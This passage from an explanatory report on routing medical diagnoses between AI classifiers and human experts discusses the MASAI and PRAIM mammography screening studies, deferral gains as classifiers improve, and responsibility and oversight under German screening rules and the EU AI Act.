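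Disagreement with the AI is also a useful warning that the clinician may be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) compares experts' first diagnoses with an AI's on 200 cases. The experts were right on 162 (81%). They were right on 148 of the 158 cases where the AI agreed with them (94%), but on only 14 of the 42 where it disagreed (33%). Sending those 42 cases to a second doctor, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, could catch up to 28 of the 38 errors. Switching to the AI's answer would be riskier, because both diagnoses can be wrong. The experts made little use of the warning, since seeing the AI's output did not substantially improve their accuracy.

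### Prospective studies

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The control group had standard double reading. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

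The AI in MASAI therefore determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, with a minimum of one. It did not choose between radiologists or predict whether any of them would be right.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below the preset limit of 1.20, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

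These results are much better evidence than a simulation because real radiologists made the decisions with the system in place. But the trial tested the score-based routing and the detection aid together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The detection aid may well account for most of the gain in sensitivity, since we wouldn't expect fewer readers to find more cancers.

The German PRAIM study came closer to deferral, using the referral method that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated as highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to reconsider. Unlike in the simulation,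 radiologists still read every examination.

Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women recalled for more tests was about the same. These figures are adjusted for differences between pairs of readers and for the fact that radiologists chose when to use the AI, which they did more often on examinations it had labelled as normal. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI. Because the result depends so much on adjustment, it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be.

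PRAIM also shows that radiologists may not behave as the simulation assumed. They accepted only 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also referred for discussion 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled as normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Recalls would have been 15% lower.

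Neither study tested the central idea of predicting which individual expert will be right. A direct test could randomly assign cases either to the normal rota or to the radiologist predicted to do best. Each group would need about 13,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 91%. A trial that aimed to show better sensitivity in screening would need far more, because sensitivity is measured only in women with cancer, and most women screened don't have it.

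### What stronger AI leaves for the expert

As classifiers improve, fewer cases are worth deferring to a human expert. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of clear scans and 80% of blurred ones, while a classifier is right on 85% and 75%. Deferring every scan to the radiologist gives five more correct answers per 100 scans. If a new classifier is right on 95% of clear scans and 78% of blurred ones, only the blurred scans are worth deferring, and deferring them gives two more correct answers per 100 blurred scans.

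Smaller gains also require more precise estimates. Measuring the radiologist's 80% accuracy on blurred scans to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 of her answers on those scans. A context set of 50 answers would barely help to decide whether she or the new classifier was better.

The tuberculosis part of Dvijotham and colleagues' study shows this effect with real readings. It used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, radiologists' readings and the results of five commercial classifiers. CoDoC raised the specificity of three classifiers by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but did not significantly improve on the two strongest. To test whether any rule based on the classifier's score could have done so, the researchers trained a rule on the test cases themselves and let it defer to radiologists in up to ten separate ranges of scores.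 Even with this advantage, it barely beat the classifiers alone. A model that also used the image or the radiologist's record might find a few cases worth deferring, but probably not many, because the radiologists were much less accurate overall.

A better classifier can also change which cancers get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the classifier used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read falls by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version therefore improved on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but was no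 better at picking out the ones they miss.

Sometimes the AI is better on one kind of error and worse on the other. In the retrospective part of the UK study, which used 115,973 mammograms, Google's classifier had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the classifier finds nearly two more cancers and raises about nine more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the classifier is clearly better. An expert would then be most useful reviewing the mammograms it flags, where she could remove some of the false alarms, as long as she didn't dismiss too many of the extra cancers.

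Predicting individual accuracy is most useful when AI is better than some experts and worse than others. In a set of older reader studies cited by *ESR Essentials* (2025), a classifier outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. A system that models only the average radiologist would tend to assign cases to such a classifier, even when one of the better 39% is on duty. Once a classifier outperforms every expert overall, the only reason to defer is that an expert may have information it lacks or may do better on certain cases.

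*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97% for the AI, 90.1% for junior doctors and 96.8% for senior doctors. Combining the AI with senior doctors raised accuracy to 98.1%, a gain over senior doctors alone of about one case in the 100 tested. The combination took account of the expert in a very simple way, giving the AI 70% of the weight when the doctor was junior and 50% when the doctor was senior.

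In Huang and colleagues' study of a language model, the junior specialists' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, to 26% on the rarest, while the AI's did not decline significantly. For most of the doctors, a rule that sent them the rarest diseases and left the common ones to the AI would therefore divide the cases the wrong way round. The one senior specialist was right on 66% of the cases and the AI on 57%, so she might have been worth consulting more widely, although the difference could be due to chance. The AI typically erred by preferring complicated explanations and suspecting cancer too readily. For example, it could mistake high calcium caused by long immobility for a sign of cancer.

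Six other doctors in the study saw the AI's output from the start. Of the 82 cases, each doctor was right on between 3 and 14 that the AI got wrong, and wrong on between 6 and 20 that it got right. A perfect rule for choosing between the AI and the doctor who was right on 14 of its errors would have raised accuracy from the AI's 57% to 74%. The AI was a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably leave less to gain.

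### Who is responsible for a routed case

A clinician who answers a deferred case is responsible for the answer in much the same way as for any other diagnosis. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system keeps a case and no clinician sees it. The manufacturer built the classifier, but the hospital may have chosen the threshold, the weight given to a missed diagnosis and the data used to estimate its experts' accuracy.

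Germany's screening programme avoids this problem by requiring people to make the decisions. As Eisemann and colleagues explain, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist before anyone recalls the woman. PRAIM followed these rules because radiologists also read the examinations that the AI had labelled as normal. Letting a system decide those examinations by itself, as in the researchers' calculation, would require changing the rules.

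The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broader requirements for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Manufacturers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a doctor to repeat every decision, and it doesn't settle who must compensate a patient if the system routes her case badly.

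Putting a person in charge does not ensure that they check the AI's output carefully. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had labelled as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those it had left unlabelled. Normal examinations are quicker to read, which may explain the difference, but the label may also have made radiologists less careful. The junior residents who followed wrong risk estimates were also formally free to ignore them.

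The person overseeing a routed case needs to know why the system kept it or handed it over. The hospital should therefore record the classifier's probability, the expert's estimated sensitivity and specificity, the error penalties in force that day, and the name of whoever could have overridden the decision. If a patient is harmed, investigators can then find out whether the classifier was wrong, the estimate of the expert's accuracy was wrong, or the hospital had set the penalty for a missed disease too low.
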